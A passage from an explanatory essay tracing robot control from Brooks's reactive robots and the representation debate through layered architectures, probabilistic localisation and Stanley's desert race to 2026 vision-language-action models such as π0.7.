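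Herbert illustrates what "the world is its own best model" means in practice. It detected whether it was carrying a can by measuring the gap between its fingers, whereas a classical robot would have stored a statement that it was carrying one. When its hand was empty, Herbert followed one set of rules at doorways, such as turning left after going south through a door, and when it held a can, it followed another set that took it back. If the can fell, the measurement changed at once, while a stored statement would have become false. But the rules had to suit the route, so Connell had to build into them some of the information that a map would have held.

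Brooks reports that Herbert found cans reliably in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours. It completed the whole job, from setting out to returning with a can, only once, possibly because its chips worked loose from their sockets after 15 minutes or less on average. These results are decent evidence for the separate skills, but one complete run is very little evidence of how reliably they worked together.

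The six-legged robot Genghis weighed about a kilogram and had two motors per leg, one for swinging and one for lifting. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes how its control system was built in eight steps, from standing up to following a person, and ended with 57 modules. The first 32 were enough for walking on easy ground. Whenever a leg was in the air, its own module swung it forward. A shared module adjusted the legs to bring the sum of the six swing angles back to zero, so the other legs moved back a little and pushed the body forward. One more module triggered the lifts, for example three legs at a time every 1.2 seconds. No part of the system held a description of the ground or of the robot's position.

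Modules added later made Genghis steadier. On a test course with one obstacle 5 centimetres high, modules that eased off a leg under heavy load reduced the variation in pitch (forward and backward tilt) by 35 per cent, and further modules brought the reduction to 47 per cent. Brooks doesn't give the number of runs, but he compared versions of one robot directly, which few projects of the time attempted.

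Such behaviour can take very little computing. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars from the same laboratory, each avoided obstacles and chased moving objects with a program that fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates. The Stanford Cart's long pauses therefore came from extracting obstacles from pictures, not from avoiding them.

Nobody ran a fair test of these robots against Shakey, which would have given both designs the same sensors and the same task in the same building full of people. Shakey could follow a typed order to move a particular box to a particular door two rooms away. The newer robots had less specific tasks: Allen had no boxes to tell apart, Herbert would take any can, and Genghis followed whatever warm thing moved. They also had better hardware than Shakey.

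### The bee that is chasing me

Shakey's programs used the symbol BOX1 for one particular box and had to keep track of which box that was. Philip Agre and David Chapman avoided this tracking in Pengi, a 1987 program that played the video game Pengo. The player controls a penguin in a maze of ice blocks. Bees chase the penguin, which can kill them by kicking blocks at them. *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993) describes how the program worked.

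Pengi had no plan and no stored map of the maze. It had rules, such as running away when a bee gave chase, and symbols that represented things by their role in the penguin's current activity, like "the block I'm pushing" and "the bee that is chasing me". If one bee gave up and another took over, "the bee that is chasing me" referred to the new bee. The program needed no record of which bee was which, so it couldn't confuse two identical bees as Shakey could have confused two identical boxes.

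Symbols of this kind do not help when a robot must recognize a particular object, such as when someone asks it to return the same bottle it borrowed yesterday. They also require the object to be in view or findable by looking. Vera and Simon point out that everything in Pengo is on the screen, that Pengi controls only one penguin, and that Pengi's programmers had to supply rules for every possible state of the game.

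### Where to divide a system

Brooks wrote that one of the principles behind Allen was to rethink the connection between two parts of a system, or divide the system differently, if the connection becomes nearly as complicated as the parts. Haugeland based an argument about minds on a similar idea in his 1990s essay *Mind Embodied and Embedded*.

He begins by arguing that something is a separate part if it interacts with the rest of the system in only a few well-defined ways. A resistor in a radio is a part because it affects the rest of the radio only through the voltage and current in its two wires, so any resistor with the same rating could replace it. One-inch cubes sawed from the radio would not be parts in this sense, because dozens of unrelated things would have to match up across every cut.

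GOFAI assumes a boundary around thought, with messages such as "the door is open" coming in and "go through the door" going out. Haugeland denies that people have such a boundary. When a typist types the letter A, the nerve signals to the hand depend on the length of the fingers, the strength of the muscles and where the hand already is, so they are not a general instruction that would work with somebody else's hand. Perception also involves a great many signals, and many of them depend on how the body is moving. He concludes that mind, body and world are too closely connected to count as separate parts.

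If he is right, a single interface between sensing and thought divides the system in the wrong place. The classical robots partly support this view. Shakey's object-finding program needed help from the world model to interpret a picture, and MIT's block-copying system worked only once later stages could make earlier ones re-examine the image. In both cases, passing a finished description in one direction was not enough. Allen's layers needed only small messages between them because each layer had access to the sensors and could influence the motors.

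Haugeland's argument leaves room for narrow interfaces in some tasks. A road-following van could steer by two numbers, the road's direction and its distance from the vehicle. People can also plan well from messages that contain little information. Someone told by telephone that the front door is locked can decide to go round the back. How much information must cross the interface depends on the task, so the argument is strongest against a single description that has to serve every task a robot might have.

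### Symbols, models and control

Simon, who had helped formulate the physical symbol system hypothesis, held that the new robots were consistent with it. Vera and Simon define a symbol as any pattern that can designate something, including a pattern of sensor readings or a movement. The robot Allen turned sonar echoes into numbers, processed them and produced numbers that drove the motors. Vera and Simon therefore call Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems".

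They also show that a symbolic program can work without a stored model. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player has to move a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never put a larger disc on a smaller one. One program solves it from a list of goals in memory and doesn't need to look at the pegs. If somebody moves a disc, the program is lost. A second program looks at the puzzle before every move:

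1. It finds the largest disc that is not yet on the target peg.
2. If that disc is free to move there, it moves it.
3. Otherwise it finds the largest disc in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg, repeating this step until some disc can move.

With three discs, the middle disc blocks the largest and the smallest blocks the middle one, so the program moves the smallest disc to the target peg and checks the discs' positions again. If somebody rearranges the discs halfway through, the program continues from the new position.

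Whether Allen used symbols depends on the definition. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) reserves "symbolic" for representations that a system can combine into larger ones, whose meaning depends on the meanings of the parts. The numbers on Allen's connections don't meet this definition, but the choice of definition doesn't affect how well Allen avoids people. The puzzle programs are more informative, because both use symbols and only one copes with interference. Shakey acted on an outdated entry because it relied on memory instead of looking, and a robot that stored its model as a picture would have had the same problem.

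Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's robots have as much or as little representation as traditional ones, and that Brooks's real break with classical AI was rejecting central control. Brooks's statements partly support this. In 1991 he called it "invalid" to criticise him for wanting no representation at all, since a layer could hold a partial model suited to its own task. But he listed the absence of a central model and the absence of central control as separate principles. One can be absent without the other, because a robot could keep one shared map and still let many independent modules act on it.

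The robot Toto had a map and could plan routes with it, though no central program read the map or made the plan. Maja Matarić programmed Toto to follow walls and recognise landmarks such as corridors. Each new landmark got its own small group of modules, linked to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed buttons that activated the group for that place. The signal spread from neighbour to neighbour, adding up the distance, until it reached the group for Toto's present location, which then indicated the direction of the shortest route.

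### Foresight and the limits of the evidence

Kirsh presents Brooks's challenge as the claim that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts, and he accepts that this is true of a surprising amount of it. A person can do a jigsaw puzzle largely by looking, because the pieces and the gaps usually determine what fits. For Kirsh, having a concept means recognising a property that different things share and being able to consider whether something else might have it. For example, someone with the concept of red can think about painting a white door red.

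This ability matters when the right action depends on something the senses can't yet supply. Kirsh's examples include taking precautions against a future danger, following a new recipe and rearranging a refrigerator to make room for a pot. He also argues that conceptual thought can be fast, since a speaker composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words in a fraction of a second.

In his 1990 paper, Brooks asked critics who objected that his robots couldn't do some particular task to treat all research programmes equally. He argued that nobody faults a medical expert system for being unable to climb mountains, and that an elephant may have intelligence worth studying even though it doesn't play chess. This is a fair defence of a young research programme, but it gives no reason to expect that adding more layers will eventually produce foresight. By 1991 he could also cite the robot Toto,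 which had goals, made predictions and planned routes.

Toto answers only part of the objection. Vera and Simon give the example of a chimpanzee that a person carries to hidden food in an area it knows well. The chimpanzee will take the most direct way back to the food, whatever path the person took. Toto's routes followed the links between neighbouring landmarks, so it had no obvious way to work out a short cut it had never travelled. It also couldn't predict what would happen if it pushed a box in front of a door. Brooks acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether his approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems, and added that the same was true of symbolic AI.

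Müller lists three practical weaknesses from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Robots of this kind have trouble combining sensor data over time, their task is hard to change, and their behaviour becomes hard to understand as the number of interacting modules grows. Shakey compares best with them when the task changes. A new typed sentence gave it a new goal within its small repertoire, whereas Herbert would have needed new rules to deliver cans to a different office.

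Oren Etzioni's 1993 reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, questioned whether the research needed physical robots and proposed studying "softbots", programs that act inside a computer system by giving commands and reading the results. Other users can move or delete files while a softbot works, so its information goes out of date much as Shakey's did. Brooks had already dismissed typed input as ungrounded. Both were partly right about how to study the failures of classical robots. A softbot has no camera images to misread and no wheels to slip, so researchers can use its failures to find weaknesses in planning or in keeping a model current. But Shakey and the Cart had much of their trouble getting facts from images, and softbots can't be used to study that problem.

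Brooks's robot Allen was enough to refute the assumption that a machine must build a complete model before it can move sensibly among people, although the people around it walked slowly. The evidence is poor for the much stronger claim that no task needs a stored model. The robots that stored least could sense nearly everything they needed for their jobs, and when Toto had to reach places beyond its sensors, Matarić gave it a map. Brooks still expected his approach to extend eventually to human intelligence. He denied privately believing that a mixture of reasoning and reactive layers was necessary, and called the matter an empirical question. By 1991 other groups were already building such mixtures.

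## Later robots that kept a model and a planner

Several later robots kept a world model and a planner but changed some other part of the sense-think-act cycle, and many worked well. Some had an extra layer of software between the planner and the motors. Others stored probabilities where Shakey had stored definite facts, and a car that did this won a 212-kilometre desert race in 2005. The newest robots learn from examples how to turn pictures and words into movements. By 2026 such robots could do some housework in homes they had never entered, though they still failed often.

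### A layer between the planner and the motors

In the late 1980s James Firby, then at Yale, worked on carrying out the plan, the stage that earlier researchers had found least interesting. He proposed the *reactive action package*, or RAP, which covers one task, such as getting into the next room. A RAP contains a test for whether the task is done and several methods of doing it, each listed with the conditions it suits. The robot picks a method that fits the situation, tries it, applies the test, and picks again if the task is not done.

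The methods for getting through a doorway might be driving straight through, feeling along the frame, or asking somebody to open the door. The planner only has to produce "go to the clock room", and the robot chooses a method when it gets to the door. Shakey's routines could also retry a failed step, but they reported no reason when they stopped trying.

Around 1990, at least three groups independently put a program of this kind between a planner and a set of fast reactions. One of the designers was Connell, who had programmed the can-collecting robot Herbert. Gat, who designed another of these systems, thinks they all arrived at three layers because robots use stored information in three ways:

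| Layer | What it does | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs fast links from sensors to motors, such as following a wall | Almost nothing, and only briefly |
| Sequencer | Chooses which link to run next | What has happened so far |
| Deliberator | Plans, and does other slow calculations | Predictions about the future |

Stored information can become false when the world changes, so the layer that moves the robot depends on it least. But a robot with no memory can lose track of a smooth wall, because a sonar pulse that hits the wall at a shallow angle bounces away from the sensor.

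Gat's robot Alfred, a foot-wide cylinder with a ring of twelve sonars, dealt with this using very little memory. While following a wall, it rejected any reading much longer than the last known distance and returned to its heading at the last good reading. If it travelled two metres without another good reading, it stopped. Gat accepted that programs in the controller might fail, but wanted each one to detect its own failure so that the layers above could try something else.

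At a 1993 robot contest, Alfred had to find a coffee pot in a maze and deliver it. It had a complete map but not its own location on it. It followed a wall and recorded each turn until the sequence matched only one place in the maze. Then it searched the places where the pot could be and delivered it. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although it had no sensor for coffee pots and people had to tell it when one was near.

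One person wrote all the contest software in three days. The planner searched every possibility, which was feasible because the maze was small. Gat calls the planning layer "trivial and uninteresting" by the standards of AI, and considers that the main attraction of the design. With a good sequencer, a robot could do a complex job with a very simple planner. A single contest is weak evidence, and Alfred was given an accurate map, so it did not have to build one. Still, the robot worked while using both a model and a planner.

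The planner also restored the ability to take on a new job without being reprogrammed, which some reactive robots lacked. A small robot called Tooth, finished in 1989, fetched foam cups and carried them to a light. It ran dozens of trials without failing, but giving it a different job required rewriting its program.

Brooks objected in 1991 that such mixtures suffered from the "horizon effect", a term from computer chess. A program that looks six moves ahead may sacrifice a piece to delay a certain loss until the seventh move, where it can no longer detect the loss. Brooks argued that reactive layers similarly improved a robot's performance a little and pushed the limits of its reasoning system "a bit further into the future".

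He was right that a sequencer doesn't make long plans easier to find, and Alfred's maze was too small to test this. But the delay helps a lot if a robot's tasks need only short plans, as Shakey's mostly did. *Architectures for Autonomy* (Murphy, 2019) reports that the field had converged on planning first and then running suitable sense-act behaviours until the next step. The robot keeps a limited world model for planning.

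### Probabilities instead of facts

Gat acknowledges that the three-layer design largely ignores sensor processing and world modelling. Probabilistic robotics, which spread in the 1990s, changed both. Shakey's model gave the robot one position with a margin of error, whereas a probabilistic robot stores a probability for every place it might be and updates all these probabilities whenever it moves or senses something.

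The rule for doing this is the Bayes filter:

bel(xₜ) = η · p(zₜ | xₜ) · Σ p(xₜ | uₜ, xₜ₋₁) · bel(xₜ₋₁)

Here bel(xₜ) is the probability the robot assigns to being at place x at time t. The sum covers every place it might have been a moment earlier and uses the chance that the movement command uₜ would have taken it from there to x. The filter then multiplies the sum by p(zₜ | xₜ), the chance of getting the sensor reading zₜ at x. The factor η rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

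For example, a robot might be in a corridor with two identical doors, A and B, and a noticeboard beside door A. It assigns a 90 per cent probability to facing door A. It tries to drive on to door B, which works 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise its wheels slip and it stays where it is. If it was already at door B, the end of the corridor keeps it there. Its camera program then reports a noticeboard, which it does 80 per cent of the time at door A and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the time at door B.

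| | Door A | Door B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After the move | 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.90 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.82 |
| Multiplied by the chance of the report | 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144 | 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.082 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The robot expected to be at door B, but door A is now more likely. If it stays put and gets a second, independent report of a noticeboard, the probability of door A rises to 93 per cent. It has inferred that its wheels probably slipped, although it has no sensor for slipping. Shakey stored a single position with a margin of error, which could not represent "at door A or at door B" because a margin wide enough to cover both doors would also have covered the places between them, which were not possible positions.

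This takes a lot of computing. A floor 20 metres square, divided into 10-centimetre squares with 72 possible headings in each, gives 2.88 million combinations of position and heading. Many robots therefore use a *particle filter*, which keeps perhaps a few thousand guesses. It moves each guess according to the command, with some random error, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit the next sensor reading.

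In 1985 Moravec and Alberto Elfes published a mapping method, now called the *occupancy grid*, that stores the probability that each square of floor is occupied. Suppose the sonar registers an object 70 per cent of the time when a square is occupied and 30 per cent of the time when it is empty. Three detections in a row raise the probability from 50 to 93 per cent. If somebody then takes the object away, the probability stays at 93 per cent until the robot scans the square again, and three empty readings bring it back to 50.

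Later methods estimate the map and the robot's position together, whereas Shakey's vision program needed a nearly correct position first.

These methods faced a hard test in 1997, when the robot Rhino guided visitors through a museum in Bonn for six days. It covered 18.6 kilometres, far more than Shakey. Wolfram Burgard and colleagues describe the robot in *Experiences with an Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* (1999). Crowds often blocked its sensors, so the program that estimated its position discarded readings that were much shorter than the map predicted, since these probably came from people. The builders supplied the map, which included glass cases that the sensors could miss.

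Rhino's tour program was written in GOLOG, a language based on the situation calculus, the same logic in which McCarthy and Hayes had found the frame problem. So a robot could choose its next exhibit by formal logic and still move safely through a crowd, as long as other programs tracked its position and avoided obstacles. This is some of the best evidence that the classical robots did not fail because they used logic for the think step.

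### Stanley's desert race

In March 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle got further than 12 kilometres. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a new 212-kilometre course. Stanley, a Volkswagen converted by a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun, won in 6 hours and 54 minutes, averaging 31 km/h.

Stanley built a model of the ground and used it to plan a path. Five laser scanners on the roof measured the terrain ahead, and a program labeled each square of a map as drivable, blocked or unknown. Another program then chose a path through the drivable squares.

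The main difficulty was that small errors in the car's estimated tilt produced obstacles that did not exist. An error of half a degree shifts the apparent height of a point 20 metres away by about 17 centimetres, so two scans of the same flat ground could differ enough to look like a step. The team's account, *Stanley: The Robot that Won the DARPA Grand Challenge* (2006), describes how the program allowed for more error when more time had passed between two measurements. The team tuned the program by having a person drive over safe ground, which provided examples of drivable terrain.

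The lasers could detect obstacles reliably only to about 22 metres, which was too short for driving at high speed. A camera extended the range to about 70 metres. Its program learned the colour of the ground the lasers had just found clear and looked for the same colour further ahead. It kept relearning as the car drove, whereas the Autonomous Land Vehicle's program used a colour rule that engineers had chosen by hand.

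Stanley had a central model, but no master program controlled the roughly 30 programs that ran in parallel on the car. Stanley's success shows that a robot can build a model and plan with it fast enough to drive at speed.

Stanley is weaker evidence about symbolic reasoning, because its model consisted of measurements and map squares, and its planner didn't reason about objects such as boxes or doors. DARPA also supplied the route as a list of closely spaced points and kept ordinary traffic off the course. Stanley would have needed further abilities to choose its own route or predict what people on the road were about to do.

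### Learning the interfaces

Shakey's team had to write a vision routine for every new predicate. Toki Migimatsu and Jeannette Bohg found an easier way in *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (2022), using the preconditions and effects that STRIPS had introduced. If a video shows somebody putting a cup in a drawer, the cup must be outside the drawer at the start and inside it at the end. Their program used such facts to label the pictures, then trained a neural network on them to recognise "in". People had to label only the action in each video.

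The trained network did about as well as one trained on fully hand-labelled pictures, and a real robot used such networks to check its progress and correct its plan. This makes the first interface, from pictures to symbols, much easier to build. But people still chose the predicates and wrote the list of effects, so any predicate they hadn't thought of would be missing.

Google's SayCan (2022) replaced the planner with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which chooses among a fixed list of skills. If somebody says "I spilled my drink, can you help?", the language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a useful next step. A second program uses the camera picture to estimate how likely each skill is to succeed from where the robot is now. SayCan multiplies the two estimates and runs the skill with the highest product.

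For example, the language model might score "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.4. With no sponge in view, the chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the robot goes to find a sponge. Once a sponge is in front of the robot, picking it up has the higher product.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84 per cent of the time and carried it out successfully 74 per cent of the time. The language model had learned from text that a spill calls for a sponge, so nobody had to write that rule, and this was real progress on finding what is relevant. But SayCan could not easily recover when a skill failed after the second program had rated it likely to succeed.

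A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera pictures and an instruction and produces movements directly, so it needs no list of skills. Developers usually start with a network trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

### Two levels in π0.7

The company Physical Intelligence released a vision-language-action model called π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe how it works with a slower network that decides what to do next. Given the task "clean the kitchen", the system goes through these steps:

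1. The high-level network takes the task, the camera pictures and the steps so far, and writes the next step in words, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator draws what the cameras should show once the robot has made progress on that step. This takes 1.25 seconds, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.
3. The action model takes the instruction, the drawn pictures, the current and recent camera pictures, and the positions of the robot's joints. It produces the next 50 movement commands.
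4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these commands, then continues with a new set based on fresh pictures.

The drawings supply details that the words leave out. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle, but a picture of the gripper on the handle does. Ai and colleagues call the image generator a "world model", although, unlike Shakey's model, it is not a stored description of the room.

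| Part of the system | How often it produces something new |
|---|---|
| High-level network | For each new step |
| Image generator | For each new step, or after 4 seconds |
| Action model | 2 to 3 times a second |
| Movement commands | 50 times a second on most of the robots, 20 on the heaviest arms |

The action model takes at most 127 milliseconds to produce a new set of commands. On most of the robots, every movement is therefore based on a picture little more than 0.6 seconds old, compared with up to 15 minutes for the Stanford Cart. If somebody moves a cup on the counter, π0.7 can adjust its reach without waiting for a new plan.

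Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, with sequences of three to six instructions. It followed far more of them correctly than the company's earlier models did. Across their experiments, success rates were often above 90 per cent on tasks from the training data, and between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. If each task succeeded 80 per cent of the time, and failures were independent and nothing corrected them, a job of five such tasks would succeed about a third of the time.

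One new combination was folding a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The training data included shirt folding only on smaller robots. The system succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded a shirt with them, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. Some of the system's failures may therefore come from the arms or the unfamiliar setup rather than a lack of understanding.

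Planning was still a weak point on long, unfamiliar jobs. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), when someone just told the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team then trained the high-level network on those spoken instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. Nobody had to record new movements, which suggests the robot could already make the movements it needed but had lacked the right sequence of steps.

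Other developers divide the work similarly. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with three levels of control. A slow network interprets the scene and sets goals, a second sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, and a third adjusts the robot's balance 1,000 times a second. This resembles the three-layer robots of the 1990s, except that Figure trained all three levels, and the top one sends the next a set of numbers instead of the readable plan Gat's deliberator would have sent. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's newest system, in which one model plans the steps and tracks progress while another moves the robot.

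### Old failures in new robots

A robot that acts mainly on its current camera image can lose track of what it has already done. In *MemoryVLA* (2025), Hao Shi and colleagues give the example of a button that looks almost the same before and after a robot presses it, so a model without a memory can't determine whether to press it again. They added a store of past observations to a vision-language-action model. Its success rate on long tasks of this kind was 26 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier model they tested.

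Shakey had the opposite problem, because it rarely checked its memories. π0.7 uses up to six earlier pictures from each camera, taken a second apart. It matched or outperformed specially trained models on tests such as finding an object hidden in a drawer and putting three mugs on a coffee machine in turn. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a system that combines short-term and long-term memory and can handle tasks longer than ten minutes.

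A model may also learn to ignore instructions if the robots in its training recordings always do the same thing in a certain scene. Physical Intelligence's recordings included moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never the reverse. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, earlier models did poorly, and π0.7 needed the drawn pictures to succeed. Someone who had only watched these models do the usual task would have overestimated how well they understood the word "fridge".

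Unfamiliar homes are still hard for robots. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) reports Figure's September 2026 results for a newer model, Helix 2.5. In 30 homes that were new to the robots, they finished the whole job, such as making a bed or folding towels, in 56 per cent of trials. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in 9 per cent.

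Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports average task progress of 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, and 0.54 when the robot had to adapt its movements. A change in the scene's appearance would have defeated Shakey's vision programs, but it barely affected this model, which had much more trouble adapting its movements.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that robots will not learn to use their hands well from videos of people, because the videos leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks cites an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to light a match. He adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare the right data, and that they have no such tradition for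 touch.

The 2026 robots support part of this argument. π0.7 folds laundry, makes espresso and peels vegetables with simple grippers, using cameras and joint positions, so a good deal of skilled work is possible without a sense of touch like ours. But Figure added touch sensors to its robot's fingertips that can detect a weight of three grams, and the robot used them to pick out single pills and to push exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. Brooks's argument is most plausible for jobs like these, but Figure shows them as demonstrations without success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the robot can do them.

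In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), Oka gave 13 language models one written task for each problem and scored five answers from each. Several of the commercial models scored consistently high. Such a test can show that a model picks out the relevant facts in a written situation, but whoever wrote the situation has already left out nearly everything irrelevant, which Dennett's robots could not do for themselves.

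A written test shows even less about grounding, because it contains nothing for a symbol to refer to. Tests on robots are more informative. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to pick up "the object I would use to eat soup" and the fruit on the largest plate, and it did much better than earlier models. To succeed, it had to connect each description to a particular spoon or piece of fruit in front of it. This is close to what Harnad asked of a grounded system, though on a very small scale.

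Sridharan does not expect larger learned models to remove the remaining failures. In *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, Sridharan argues that these models need too much data and computing, are hard to understand, and may make arbitrary decisions in really new situations. The paper proposes using them as one tool among several in a system that also reasons explicitly.

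One such system uses logic with default assumptions to make a broad plan, such as moving a cup to the kitchen. For each step, the robot uses probabilities to reason about only the relevant part of a more detailed description, which limits how much it has to consider at once. In a related project on working with unfamiliar partners, Sridharan and a colleague reported better performance than competing methods, using 5,000 training examples where those methods needed several hundred thousand.

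That is a strong result for learning from little data, but predicting what a partner will do is a different problem from folding a shirt. The case for explicit reasoning is stronger in jobs like the air fryer, where the robot could make the movements but lacked the right sequence of steps. Even there, Physical Intelligence fixed the problem by training the robot on a person's spoken instructions, without writing rules.
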